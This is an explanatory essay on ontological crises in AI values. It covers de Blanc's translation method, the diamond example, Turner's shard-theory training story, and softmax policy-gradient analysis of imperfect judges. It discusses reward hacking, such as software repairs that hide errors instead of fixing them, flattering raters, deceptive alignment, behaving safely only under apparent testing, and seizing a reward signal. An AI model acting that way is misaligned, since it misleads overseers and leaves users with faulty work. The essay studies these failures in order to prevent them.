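# Whether an AI system's values can adapt to its new concepts when its feedback cannot judge them

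## Changing concepts and the feedback that shapes values

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world, such as pieces and squares for a chess program or atoms and bonds for a chemist. Ontologies change with learning, but an agent's goals are stated in particular concepts. If the agent stops using those concepts, it may no longer be clear which outcomes would satisfy the goal. This problem is called an ontological crisis. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, gives loss of religious faith as the human example. Motives that depended on the believer's old view of life stop making sense, and the believer has to rebuild a set of preferences to fit a new view.

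### When a goal loses its concepts

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave the problem its usual formulation. De Blanc's agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state in its ontology, and it acts to bring about states with high numbers. Programmers can write such a rule by hand only for an ontology they understand. But an agent that can never change its ontology is not very powerful, so de Blanc considered one that starts with concepts its programmers understand and later replaces them with better ones. Suppose it begins with classical physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function does too. In the quantum physics that the agent adopts later, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new ontology may not mention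 them at all, in which case the utility function cannot be applied.

De Blanc proposed translating states of the new ontology, O₁, into states of the old one, O₀, because the agent's utility function U covers only the old states. If a map φ takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀ (or to a probability distribution over several), the agent can score a new state by translating it and then applying U, so its new utility function is U∘φ. Choosing φ is the hard part, and de Blanc did it using only the structure of the two models. He paired φ with a second map running the other way. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's result there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result in the first model. The two models should also give matching predictions of the agent's sensor readings. He measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler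 divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and used a program to search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tested this method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It first models the corridor as four cells, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the new right-hand cell to the old one and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old interior cells. Under this mapping, the right end of the longer corridor is worth 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect. This is a very small success, and de Blanc himself called the method ad hoc. It is also not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

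The method also chooses a translation without anyone's input. It finds the most faithful translation between two models, on the assumption that the programmers would want that one. A now-standard example about diamonds gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical system trained to produce diamond. Its programmers know atomic physics, so they label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. They also hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model, the part that predicts what happens. The system then develops nuclear physics, and its world model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The tool finds no carbon, so every likely outcome gets the same rating.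 The system's actions then depend on the tiny remaining probability that its universe contains fundamental carbon atoms somewhere.

A person would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia article on the same example, calls this step utility rebinding and points out that it raises questions the old concept never settled. Once the system knows about neutrons, does carbon-14, which has the same chemistry and two extra neutrons, count as carbon for making diamonds? The article compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees after learning that minds are made of parts, some of which chimpanzees have. A faithful map between two theories of physics will not answer either question, so a person or some process has to decide.

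Such questions can arise without a revolution in physics. According to Arbital, a real system would probably run into the problem much earlier, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong put ontology changes at one end of a continuum, with the smallest changes in an agent's surroundings at the other.

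In all these imagined agents, though, somebody attached the goal by hand to a particular list of objects. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls labels given in the terms of a world model brittle if the ontology is liable to change. A reader commenting under the Arbital article goes further and calls the whole problem an artifact of the toy example. The reader argues that a system that has learned what "programmer" refers to can use the same mechanism to learn what it refers to under a new physics, or, more likely, that its beliefs about the referent will adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics. The same reader grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem. Soares had earlier suggested, similarly, that a system that infers a better world model could reinterpret its old training data and attach the value labels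 afresh. He thought the idea promising but far from usable.

### Where a modern system gets its concepts and its values

Today's large language models look more like that reader's picture than like de Blanc's agent. Developers train them in two broad stages.

The first is pretraining. A neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, predicts the next piece of text over an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Good prediction requires capturing regularities in whatever the text describes, so a world model forms inside the network. Nobody writes down its ontology. Since people wrote most of the text, there is some reason to expect familiar concepts, at least at first. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants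 its Claude models to have, the AI developer Anthropic gives this reason for expecting Claude to use human concepts by default. It is hard to check how far this expectation holds. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay from January 2026, notes that researchers who look inside networks recognize some of the features they find and cannot interpret many others. Either the methods are still poor or the networks really do use different concepts from ours.

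In post-training, which follows pretraining, the system writes an answer or carries out a task, and a judge gives the result a numerical score. A training rule called the policy gradient then makes behavior more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Over many rounds, this forms much of what the coming sections call learned values, the dispositions formed in training that determine which outcomes a system steers toward. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the same sequence, with post-training aimed at an assistant whose behavior fits the values in the constitution.

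Anthropic's alignment researchers found that further training on documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved a model's alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by scored behavior). Some of a system's values can therefore come from text rather than from scored behavior, and this will matter wherever the scores give no guidance.

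A "judge" here is whatever scores the AI system's behavior, and there are several kinds. The oldest kind is human. Anthropic's system card mentions paid workers who select the better of several responses and evaluate safety. People are slow and expensive, so developers also train a reward model, a network that learns from human ratings and then scores behavior in their place. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that humans were at first the only source of reliable feedback for reward models, but that this assumption quickly broke down as AI models improved.

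Much scoring is now done without a person judging each response. For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer against a known solution. This establishes whether the answer is correct but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes, not what else to reward or by how much. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, with which an AI judge assesses a response on several explicit criteria and combines the results into a single number. The same paper says that this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) adds that AI judges often evaluate a response just by reading it, and proposes a judge that can first gather evidence with tools. Reading is enough to judge tone, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a long program does what its author says.

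### The gradualist argument and its condition

In a network trained this way, values and concepts are stored in the same weights, and continued training changes both. Many people who think ontological crises are unlikely in such systems rely on that fact. According to this gradualist argument, gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so its concepts shift gradually rather than being replaced all at once. After each shift, the system's values still apply almost as well as before, and where they have slipped, the judge's scores push them back toward good behavior. On this view, values and concepts change together, a process called co-adaptation, so the values never fall far enough behind the concepts to cause a crisis.

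Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a version of this process in which reward keeps a system valuing diamonds as its world model grows. The argument answers de Blanc's original puzzle fairly well, because it replaces a single translation, which somebody would have to get right, with a long series of small corrections. If carbon-14 comes up during training, the scores can help determine whether it counts as diamond.

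De Blanc considered defining an agent's goal purely by its sensory inputs, including reward. He noted that this would avoid ontological crises, because the set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent's theories change. But he found it unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. Soares objects more bluntly that a sufficiently intelligent system built to maximize its reward signal would behave as intended only until it could seize control of that signal.

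The gradualist argument does not require reward to be the system's goal. Reward is a tool for shaping the system during training, and the hope is that the system comes to value diamonds, or people, rather than the score. De Blanc's complaint about proxies still applies in a different form, because the correction can be no better than the scores used to make it. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of someone from 500 years ago watching a physics student of 2025 reason about voltage and current. The observer could see whether a lamp came on but would have trouble judging whether the wiring was safe. A judge is in much the same position when an AI system's concepts have advanced beyond the judge's own.

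So the question is this: does the correction continue once a system uses concepts in which its judge cannot tell good behavior from bad?

### What the judge can and cannot tell apart

The answer depends on how the judge's scores relate to what people want. For example, a judge might score a diamond-making system by looking at the stones it delivers.

If the system sometimes delivers glass, the rater will usually notice and score the glass lower. The gradualist argument assumes that the rater can tell good from bad in this way. The rater can make a fair number of random errors as long as better behavior still scores higher on average. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* claims in its subtitle that post-training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards.

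Now suppose some of the stones contain carbon-14. They are radioactive, so a buyer has good reason to care, but they look like ordinary diamonds and the rater scores them the same. The scores therefore don't consistently push the system toward ordinary carbon or away from it. The system might still do the right thing, but that depends on everything else that has shaped it, including what it learned in pretraining and how it generalizes from cases the rater could judge.

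Finally, suppose the system discovers moissanite, a silicon carbide gem that splits light into colors more strongly than diamond does. A rater who goes by sparkle will consistently score it above diamond. Because the rater now reliably prefers the worse behavior, more training takes the system further from what its makers wanted. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes the equivalent for a chatbot. If raters reward answers they believe, then wherever a rater is mistaken, the chatbot gets more reward for agreeing with the rater than for telling the truth. These errors all point the same way, so they don't cancel out as random slips partly would, and a system can learn to predict them.

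The same rater can be in all of these situations, judging glass reliably while being unable to detect isotopes and being fooled by moissanite. The average score may rise throughout, so a developer who watches only the scores will have trouble knowing which situation applies to which part of the system's behavior. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge work that they could not judge unaided, often with help from other AI systems.

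## How training can carry values into new concepts

Alex Turner's 2022 diamond story sets out the gradualist argument as a sequence of training steps. Turner asked whether ordinary training methods could produce a simple system that cares about diamonds and still cares about them after it becomes intelligent. He chose diamonds because they are much easier to specify than human values. Success means only that the system ends up making a great many diamonds, not that it makes as many as possible, and the story counts as a success even though the system kills everyone along the way.

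Turner acknowledges that he made up many of the details. In 2022 he already thought language models were a likelier route to advanced AI than the robot in his story, but he wrote about the robot because he found reinforcement learning easier to reason about. So the story is a proposed mechanism rather than a forecast. It is useful because it is specific enough for critics to say which step they doubt.

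It relies on shard theory, an account of how learning systems form values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. Turner's example is someone who wants pretzels when near a bag of them but otherwise doesn't think about them. According to shard theory, a mind has many shards, and reward strengthens the ones that were active in the behavior leading up to it.

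Quintin Pope, another leading shard theorist, described the background assumptions on the podcast AXRP. He thinks that brains and language models both get most of their cognition from learning to predict their surroundings, and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then directs this cognition to useful ends. He counts as values both the tendency to come up with certain plans and the preferences among plans one has already thought of. For example, people thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine firefighters bringing her out rather than an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. Unlike de Blanc's hand-written utility function, both kinds of value work with whatever concepts the person or network already uses for prediction.

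### Attaching value to an existing concept

Turner's system starts with a large network that learns to predict text, images and other data. It then learns to move by imitating people in simulations, and engineers transfer it to a real robot. Its designers include more material about diamonds than usual, and in some of the demonstrations people walk toward diamonds because they want them. By the time anyone rewards the system, it should therefore have a concept of diamond that it uses to make predictions. This assumes that very different learners would all find "diamond" a useful category, which researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis.

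Next, the trainers reward the system for going near diamonds. The policy gradient makes approaching them more likely, but many changes inside the network could have that effect. Turner expects the update to produce something close to "if there is a diamond, move toward it". The network already has a diamond concept and can already walk, so connecting the two is a much smaller change than building a new detector.

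He gives a technical reason in a footnote. For small updates, training on an input x′ changes the network's output on another input x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), where f is the output and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the weights. The kernel is large when the network processes the two inputs in similar ways, which makes behavior built from existing features quick to learn.

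A reward for approaching diamonds does not single out diamonds, because a system that approached any gem, any shiny thing, or any object would earn it too. So in some scenes the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, a group of five chairs, another shiny white object, or some other small object. They penalize the system for approaching these and still reward it for approaching a diamond. Researchers could also look inside the network and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones.

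Turner puts this stage early, when the system knows nothing about its own training and cannot yet plan over long periods. It therefore can't avoid sapphires just to collect reward while still preferring shiny things. Turner calls the updates at this stage "honest", meaning that they change what the system tends to approach. One commenter thought he was still dismissing deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well in training to pursue other goals later. Turner's answer depends on the diamond value forming before the system understands enough to deceive anyone.

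Turner thinks that nobody needs to settle the carbon-14 question from the Arbital article in advance. Diamonds influence the system's decisions more strongly the more clearly they activate its diamond concept, so it seeks typical diamonds without applying a definition. People come to value diamonds in much the same way. This is a good answer for a system that only has to make plenty of diamonds, since it can avoid the doubtful cases. It helps less with a question such as how much chimpanzees matter, where the doubtful cases are exactly what people disagree about.

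### Why newer concepts might not take over

The trainers then give the system harder tasks than walking to a diamond. It has to win simulated chess games and solve increasingly difficult mazes. After each task it is near a diamond and gets a reward. If it solves a new maze, it probably expected a diamond at the end, so the diamond concept was active while it chose its route. The reward strengthens that concept's influence along with the maze-solving skill. Each skill grows only with its own kind of task, but diamonds are present in every rewarded episode, so Turner expects the diamond shard to grow the most.

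The trainers also offer gambles, rewarding the system for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds and penalizing it for choosing two for certain. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the system to care about the number of diamonds as well as their presence.

As the network keeps learning to predict, its world model acquires concepts that nobody planned. Some of these may track diamonds as well as the old concept does. For example, the system might represent crystals in terms that no chemist would recognize. If its decisions started to depend on that representation instead, its values might apply to different things.

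Turner expects otherwise because the old diamond concept already guides the behavior that brings reward, so each new reward strengthens its role again. That leaves little for a new concept to improve, and Turner says this "gradient starves" the alien concepts. Gradient starvation happens when a feature learned early handles the training cases so well that other features that could have done the same job get only weak updates.

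As a toy example, suppose the system approaches an object with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)), where a is the influence of the old diamond concept and b is the influence of a new concept that is active in exactly the same situations. Approaching brings a reward of 1 and staying away brings 0, so the average policy-gradient update to b is proportional to p(1 − p). If neither concept has any influence yet, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. If a has already reached 5 and b is still 0, the system approaches 99.3% of the time and p(1 − p) is about 0.0066, roughly 38 times smaller. The new concept can still gain influence, but only very slowly.

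The same calculation shows a weakness in Turner's account. The updates to a and b are equally small, so reward doesn't strengthen the old concept more for having formed first. One commenter pointed out that, in networks generally, each step of gradient descent strengthens every input that would have helped. Deep networks probably favor the older concept somewhat more than the toy model does, because the update to a weight depends on the size of the weights after it, and those tend to be larger in an established pathway. Still, most of the protection comes from the shrinking updates, which shrink only because the old concept already earns nearly all the available reward.

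If the old and new concepts differ only in cases that a judge scores identically, the scores don't favor switching to the new one, and the old concept may keep its influence by default. So Turner's mechanism might preserve values for a while even where feedback cannot correct them.

It gives much weaker protection when the judge prefers the wrong thing. Suppose the trainers start rewarding moissanite by mistake, and the system is as strongly inclined to avoid moissanite as it is to approach diamonds. In the toy model it will approach moissanite about once in every 150 encounters. Each approach brings a reward and makes the next one more likely, so the change is slow at first and then speeds up. When a commenter suggested looking for errors in Turner's rewards and then for the behavior that would exploit them, Turner replied that this kind of reinforcement learning does not search for the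 highest-scoring behavior, and that the errors it reinforces depend on what the system happens to try. That is true, and it delays the problem, but a system that explores more widely will come across more of the errors.

Starvation can also preserve a mistake. If early training attached value to shiny stones instead of diamonds, and shiny stones brought nearly as much reward, the same mechanism would slow any later change to the right concept. Much therefore depends on whether early training separates diamonds from their look-alikes.

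### Keeping up with a changing world model

A concept can also change without another concept replacing it. Inside a neural network, a concept often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activity patterns, and other parts of the network respond to activity along that direction. If further learning rotates the direction for "diamond" by one degree, a part of the network tuned to the old direction still picks up 99.98% of the signal, and the system behaves almost exactly as before. After ninety such rotations the same way, with no correction, that part would pick up nothing.

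In Turner's setup, though, training on rewarded episodes continues throughout. If the system begins to overlook diamonds, it misses rewards, and the updates reinforce whatever reconnects its behavior to diamonds. The correction doesn't have to be immediate, because a twenty-degree rotation still leaves 94% of the signal. The gradualist argument is most persuasive here, since the system can relearn the connection while most of its old behavior still works.

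One commenter in a forum discussion of the orthogonality thesis (the claim that an intelligent system can have almost any goal) is more optimistic. The commenter argues that any good utility function has to refer to concepts in the world model, so it can improve as training improves those concepts. A system that first recognizes diamonds by their sparkle might later learn about crystal structure. If it values diamonds and not sparkle, this knowledge will help it avoid lookalikes such as moissanite. The commenter adds that an agent has to make such updates anyway to avoid an ontological crisis. People also cope when changes in their picture of the world make old habits unreliable.

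Another participant asked how this would help in practice. A better world model makes it possible in principle to state a goal closer to what people want, but somebody still has to find the right concepts in it and direct the system toward them. The commenter conceded that this isn't automatic unless the system has already learned a procedure for locating those concepts, and called this the core problem of aligning deep-learning systems. This is a large concession, because it means a better world model improves the goal only after something has connected the goal to the right concept. In Turner's story, the reward makes that connection.

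Human experience gives the gradualist argument some support. People who learn that a diamond is mostly empty space between atomic nuclei don't usually stop wanting one. One commenter lists avoiding ontological crises among the good properties of human values, though lost religious faith shows that people don't always avoid them. People also get help from others, who mostly share their concepts. On AXRP, Pope said that feedback from other people shapes which of our own motives we endorse. An AI system whose concepts have moved far beyond its trainers' would not have help from others who share its concepts, at least not from humans.

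Pope also noted that the brain's reward system works throughout life, whereas developers of language models have usually saved reinforcement learning for post-training. He welcomed work from Anthropic that brought human preferences into pretraining because he thought it made the process more like human learning. The timing matters for co-adaptation because, in the usual sequence, much of a model's ontology forms before any judge has scored its behavior. Values formed in post-training then have a rich set of concepts to attach to, as Turner wants, but the ontology has mostly grown without the judge's correction. If a developer replaces the model with a newly pretrained one, the new model doesn't inherit the old one's values through its weights, so the trainers have to attach them again.

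### Whether early learning lasts

Turner needs the system to learn about diamonds early, and needs that early learning to affect everything it learns later. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post, defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training process. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly affect how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and early interventions can be powerful. If it is low, the order of training matters much less, and a network that learned first about diamonds and then about mazes would end up much like one that learned about both together.

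One commenter on the diamond story identified path dependence as Turner's main tool, but suspects that it weakens as networks grow. Each weight needs to move less in a larger network, so training may stay in a region where the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is nearly a linear function of the weights. If the loss were exactly linear, each batch of data would push the weights the same way whenever it arrived, so the order of the batches would not affect the result. The commenter also suspects that very large networks generalize well because they maintain many hypotheses at once. If so, "diamond", "gem" and some unfamiliar crystal concept might all keep some influence.

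The commenter was far from certain. Developers usually give larger networks more data, which might restore the path dependence. The parts of a network that are useful early on might also take over capacity from the rest, compounding their advantage. But the commenter thought the overall claim seemed too good to be true, because it would mean that gradient descent falls short of ideal reasoning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that being too good to be true is not a cause of failure, and that effective learning algorithms may well have helpful properties, especially if humans owe some of their own good properties to such algorithms. This is a fair reply, but it does not settle whether the claim is true.

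Turner cites some evidence about the order of learning. In experiments on common image datasets and one text dataset, neural networks learned examples in a similar order. This held across different architectures, and stronger networks learned the same examples first before moving on to others. That is some reason to think experiments on small systems could show how larger ones behave early in training, but it is little evidence about whether the early lessons persist. The researchers also built artificial datasets on which the pattern disappeared, and suggested that the pattern depends on the structure of natural data.

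Another commenter worried that small steps might carry values away from their target. If useful concepts are few and far apart, pointing a system roughly toward diamonds may be enough, because no other concept is nearby. If concepts are crowded together, rough aim may land on a different one, and training can move a value from one concept to the next. The commenter compared this to someone whose political views shift with the surrounding culture, and who may never feel any conflict because each change is small. On this account, gradual change would prevent a goal from suddenly losing its meaning, but the system might still end up with a quite different goal.

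Diamonds are a relatively easy case because people have clear names and tests for most other gems. Concepts such as honesty and helpfulness are probably harder to distinguish from similar concepts. For example, an answer that helps someone often also pleases them, so trainers would need many well-chosen examples to separate helping from pleasing.

### What harder tasks also reward

Nate Soares, whose 2015 report described the diamond problem, doubts that Turner's training would produce what Turner wants. Soares says that if the training stays focused on diamonds, it will produce an unintelligent robot that moves toward them. To make the system intelligent, the trainers have to give it tasks that require thought, and the rewards for those tasks also promote goals connected with thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expects the diamond goal to split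 into related goals, such as glitter, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds rather than having diamonds exist.

Turner thinks his tasks do require thought. He would choose ones with a high skill ceiling and a clear end condition, use self-play where appropriate, and place a diamond at the end of each. He agrees that the system will acquire other values but doesn't see this as a serious problem, because a system that values both diamonds and understanding the world could still make a great many diamonds. But he calls the related goals one of his main worries, though he thinks fairly simple measures could probably deal with them.

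This disagreement is partly about the target. Soares points out that MIRI posed the original problem to learn how to direct an intelligent system at one simple goal and nothing else. Turner thinks that such a pure maximizer is unnatural and that MIRI should not have chosen it as a subproblem. His more modest target is the relevant one for the question of changing concepts, because few people need an AI system to care about only one thing, but they do need it to keep its values as it learns new concepts.

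The sharper disagreement is about what happens when the system begins to examine its own motives. Soares expects the many small values from training to conflict, and he thinks the outcome is very sensitive to how the system resolves these conflicts. His example is a person who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, that person might decide to care about distant strangers as much as about people nearby, or to care less about people nearby. We cannot predict which motive will remain from how strong each feels beforehand.

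Turner replies that a system with a strong diamond value would reject any new set of values that it expected to produce fewer diamonds. He admits that the process is sensitive in some ways and needs much more serious study, perhaps including a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave. One commenter suggested training the system on self-reflection too, by rewarding it when it reflects and concludes that it wants more diamonds. This would extend the correction to the stage that worries Soares, but it requires a judge who can tell what the system actually concluded, which is much harder than checking whether a stone is a diamond.

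Another commenter doubted that the diamond shard would determine the outcome. The values closest to the planning machinery, such as doing science or gaining power, might have the most influence when the system first starts to reflect. The system might then treat its other values as urges to plan around. Similarly, the commenter wants ice cream on seeing it but doesn't think that eating it is a fundamental moral good.

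Turner's open problems include a possible failure during jumps in reflectivity. In his example, a system thinks of itself as a single robot, then realizes that it is running on many computers in a server farm. It had valued being near diamonds, but now it is unclear where the system is and what counts as near. Turner asks whether this value would still activate properly and expects more thought to help answer this.

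This example challenges the small-steps assumption in particular. Even if gradient descent changes the weights only slightly at a time, a system that learns one new fact about itself can draw many conclusions from it before the next update. Reward could still correct the resulting behavior afterward, provided that the behavior occurs where someone can score it and the first mistake is not too harmful.

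### Somebody has to know where the diamonds are

In every rewarded episode of Turner's story, the trainers know whether there is a diamond, because they choose the objects in the look-alike scenes and put the diamond at the end of the maze. When the task is chess, the rules determine who won. Nobody has to judge whether a clever piece of behavior was good, and a new crystal concept in the network does not make the trainers' task any harder. The maze can be far too hard for the trainers to solve, as long as they know what they put at the end of it.

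Developers can do something similar for some other goals. For example, they can plant a known flaw in a program and reward an AI system for finding it. Preparing the answer in advance is much harder when trainers want to know whether the system's new bridge design or its advice about a difficult decision is good, so they have to judge the work itself.

Turner and his critics debated at length how often the judge has to be right. Turner thinks the rewards that matter are the ones the system actually receives. A scoring rule that would give absurd results for some strange arrangement of glass and mirrors does no harm, in his view, if the system never encounters that arrangement in training. Many people in alignment research had assumed that a safe system needs a scoring rule that gives the right answer in every possible situation, including ones that a very intelligent system might invent to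 fool it. Turner thinks this requirement is nearly impossible to meet.

One critic replied that the scores in those actual situations still have to be about diamonds. The critic gave ordinary examples of what could go wrong, such as frozen software, a biased selection of stones, cubic zirconia shown by accident, or an agent that hides a diamond from the system meant to detect it. Turner did not accept that the rewards had to be so robust. He expects occasional wrong rewards to weaken the diamond value rather than ruin it, though other commenters dispute this. He also argued that even if trainers had to reward every diamond-related situation very carefully, they would have to do so only in situations that actually occurred, and only until the system became smart enough to steer its own training. After that, he expects the system to protect its own values.

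This is a much weaker requirement than a perfect scoring rule, and for diamonds it looks achievable. A jeweler with good instruments can identify the stones for as long as the trainers need. For a system with broader work, the requirement could fail simply because some tasks are hard to judge. Its training might include software too long for anyone to read carefully, or research in a field that its raters do not know. These situations actually occur, so under Turner's distinction the judge must still score them correctly. They may also occur well before the system can manage its own training, and before anyone has good reason to trust it to. Turner acknowledges that replacing human values with diamonds was a real simplification, and he expects similar stories about human values to be harder to tell, though still possible.

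## What a reward signal can and cannot correct

In Turner's story, the trainers know where the diamonds are, but trainers who have to judge the work itself can reward only what they notice about it. Suppose a company trains an AI system to repair software. The system can fix a fault (behavior A), hide the error message without fixing the fault (B), or hand back a program that still crashes (C). The company wants A. Its judge runs the returned program for a few minutes, reads the system's summary and gives a score.

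Let o(y) be everything the judge perceives about a repair y. The score depends only on this, so r(y) = g(o(y)) for some scoring rule g. If repairs A and B look the same to the judge, then o(A) = o(B), so r(A) = r(B). This holds however careful the judge is and however strongly the judge dislikes hidden faults. Random mistakes in scoring don't separate A from B on average either, because both repairs get the same mixture of scores.

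### How scores change behavior

A policy gives each possible behavior i a probability p_i. The simplest kind, a softmax policy, has one adjustable number θ_i for each behavior and sets p_i = e^θ_i / Σ_j e^θ_j. The average score is J = Σ_j p_j r_j. Raising θ_i slightly increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on J gives the policy gradient:

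dJ/dθ_i = p_i (r_i − J)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyze this simple case in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* before moving on to tasks with many steps. The term r_i − J compares the behavior's score with the average score. The change in θ_i is also proportional to p_i, because the judge can score a behavior only when the system tries it. Nothing else about the behavior appears in the formula, so if B is dangerous in a way that doesn't affect its score, the danger has no effect on training.

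Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy p0, to preserve useful behavior that the system already has. Training then maximizes J − β·KL(p‖p0). Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare his two models, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the best policy, r_i − β(log(p_i/p0(i)) + 1) + λ = 0 for every behavior, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for p_i gives the optimum:

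p*(i) ∝ p0(i) · exp(r_i/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which includes a proof, describes the result as the starting policy with an exponential tilt toward reward. Dividing the expression for A by the one for B shows what happens to their ratio:

p*(A)/p*(B) = p0(A)/p0(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If A and B have the same score, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays exactly where it started.

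### One system under different judges

Suppose β = 0.25 and the system initially produces A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. Each extra point of score multiplies a behavior's weight by e⁴, or about 54.6. If the judge isn't fooled by B and gives A a score of 1 and B and C scores of 0, the weights are 0.30 × 54.6 = 16.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. A's final probability is 16.4/17.1, or about 0.96. The table compares this judge with three others.

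| The judge | Scores for A, B, C | Average score before and after | Final A | Final B | Final C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sees through B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Catches B one time in ten | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.75, 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Cannot tell A from B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.80, 0.995 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Slightly prefers B | 1, 1.1, 0 | 0.85, 1.07 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.003 |

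A judge who cannot tell A from B sees the average score rise from 0.80 to about 0.995, which looks like near-perfect training. Programs have almost stopped crashing, but most of the repairs are cover-ups. A has risen only because the probability that C lost went to A and B in their old proportions. Weakening the penalty would not help, because A cannot exceed 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 at any value of β.

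If the judge does see a difference, a weaker penalty amplifies it, whether the judge favors A or B. With β = 0.1, the judge who catches B one time in ten raises A to 0.62, while the judge who slightly prefers B lowers it to 0.18.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a similar result in four controlled test environments, where language models learned shortcuts such as claiming too often that their answers were correct, or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the hidden shortcut became more common.

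Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a general rule for judges that pass or fail each answer. The effect of training depends on the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes, called Youden's index. When the index is positive, training drives out bad answers, and the judge's errors mainly slow this down. When it is zero, training has no consistent direction. When it is negative, bad answers take over. They tested this by training a small language model to write Python and deliberately corrupting the scores it was trained on. Accuracy on new problems improved when the index was above zero and fell when it was below.

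This is encouraging for anyone who relies on an imperfect judge, but a single index for all bad answers can mislead. The judge who cannot tell A from B passes every A and, at the start, 71% of the bad repairs (all of B and none of C), so the index is 0.29, well above zero. By the end of training, nearly all the remaining bad repairs are B. The judge passes more than 99% of them, and the index is below 0.01, even though the judge has not changed. Rad and colleagues note that these rates may drift during training, but a developer who measured the judge's accuracy beforehand would have a reassuring number that no longer applied.

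### The advantage of being common

When A and B score the same, the penalized optimum keeps the ratio between them, but a gradient step without the penalty changes it. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.80, so the gradient is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 for A and 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for B. B's gradient is larger only because the system already does B more often.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this effect compounds. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate p_i(r_i − J) − p_j(r_j − J), so the more common of two equally good outcomes pulls further ahead, and its larger lead makes the next update favor it more. In the software example, following the plain gradient in very small steps until the average score reaches 0.995 leaves A at about 0.17 and B at 0.82. The penalized policy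 has the same average score but produces more than twice as many real repairs.

The same arithmetic can favor good behavior. If the system had started with A at 0.50 and B at 0.30, A would have finished at 0.82. This gives developers a good reason to care about a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* proves that, when two behaviors tie for the highest score and some other behavior scores lower, the ratio of the more common of the two to the less common always increases under the exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so chance also matters. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally likely, equally rewarded behaviors often ended up favoring different ones, depending on which the system happened to try early.

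A head start can even outweigh the judge's preference, at least for a while. With the judge who catches B one time in ten, the first plain gradient step is 0.075 for both A and B. If the judge caught B any less often, B's first step would be larger than A's, although A scores higher. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient steps eventually reach the best-scoring behavior in a setting like this one, but this can take a long time when that behavior starts out rare.

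Sinha and colleagues point out that a penalty for leaving the starting policy only opposes the pull toward common outcomes and needs careful tuning. They propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. In the software example, this would bring A and B to 0.50 each. That is better than 0.17 for A, but a system that hides faults half the time is still of little use. The method also has to treat A and B as different outcomes, which may be difficult if nobody can tell them apart.

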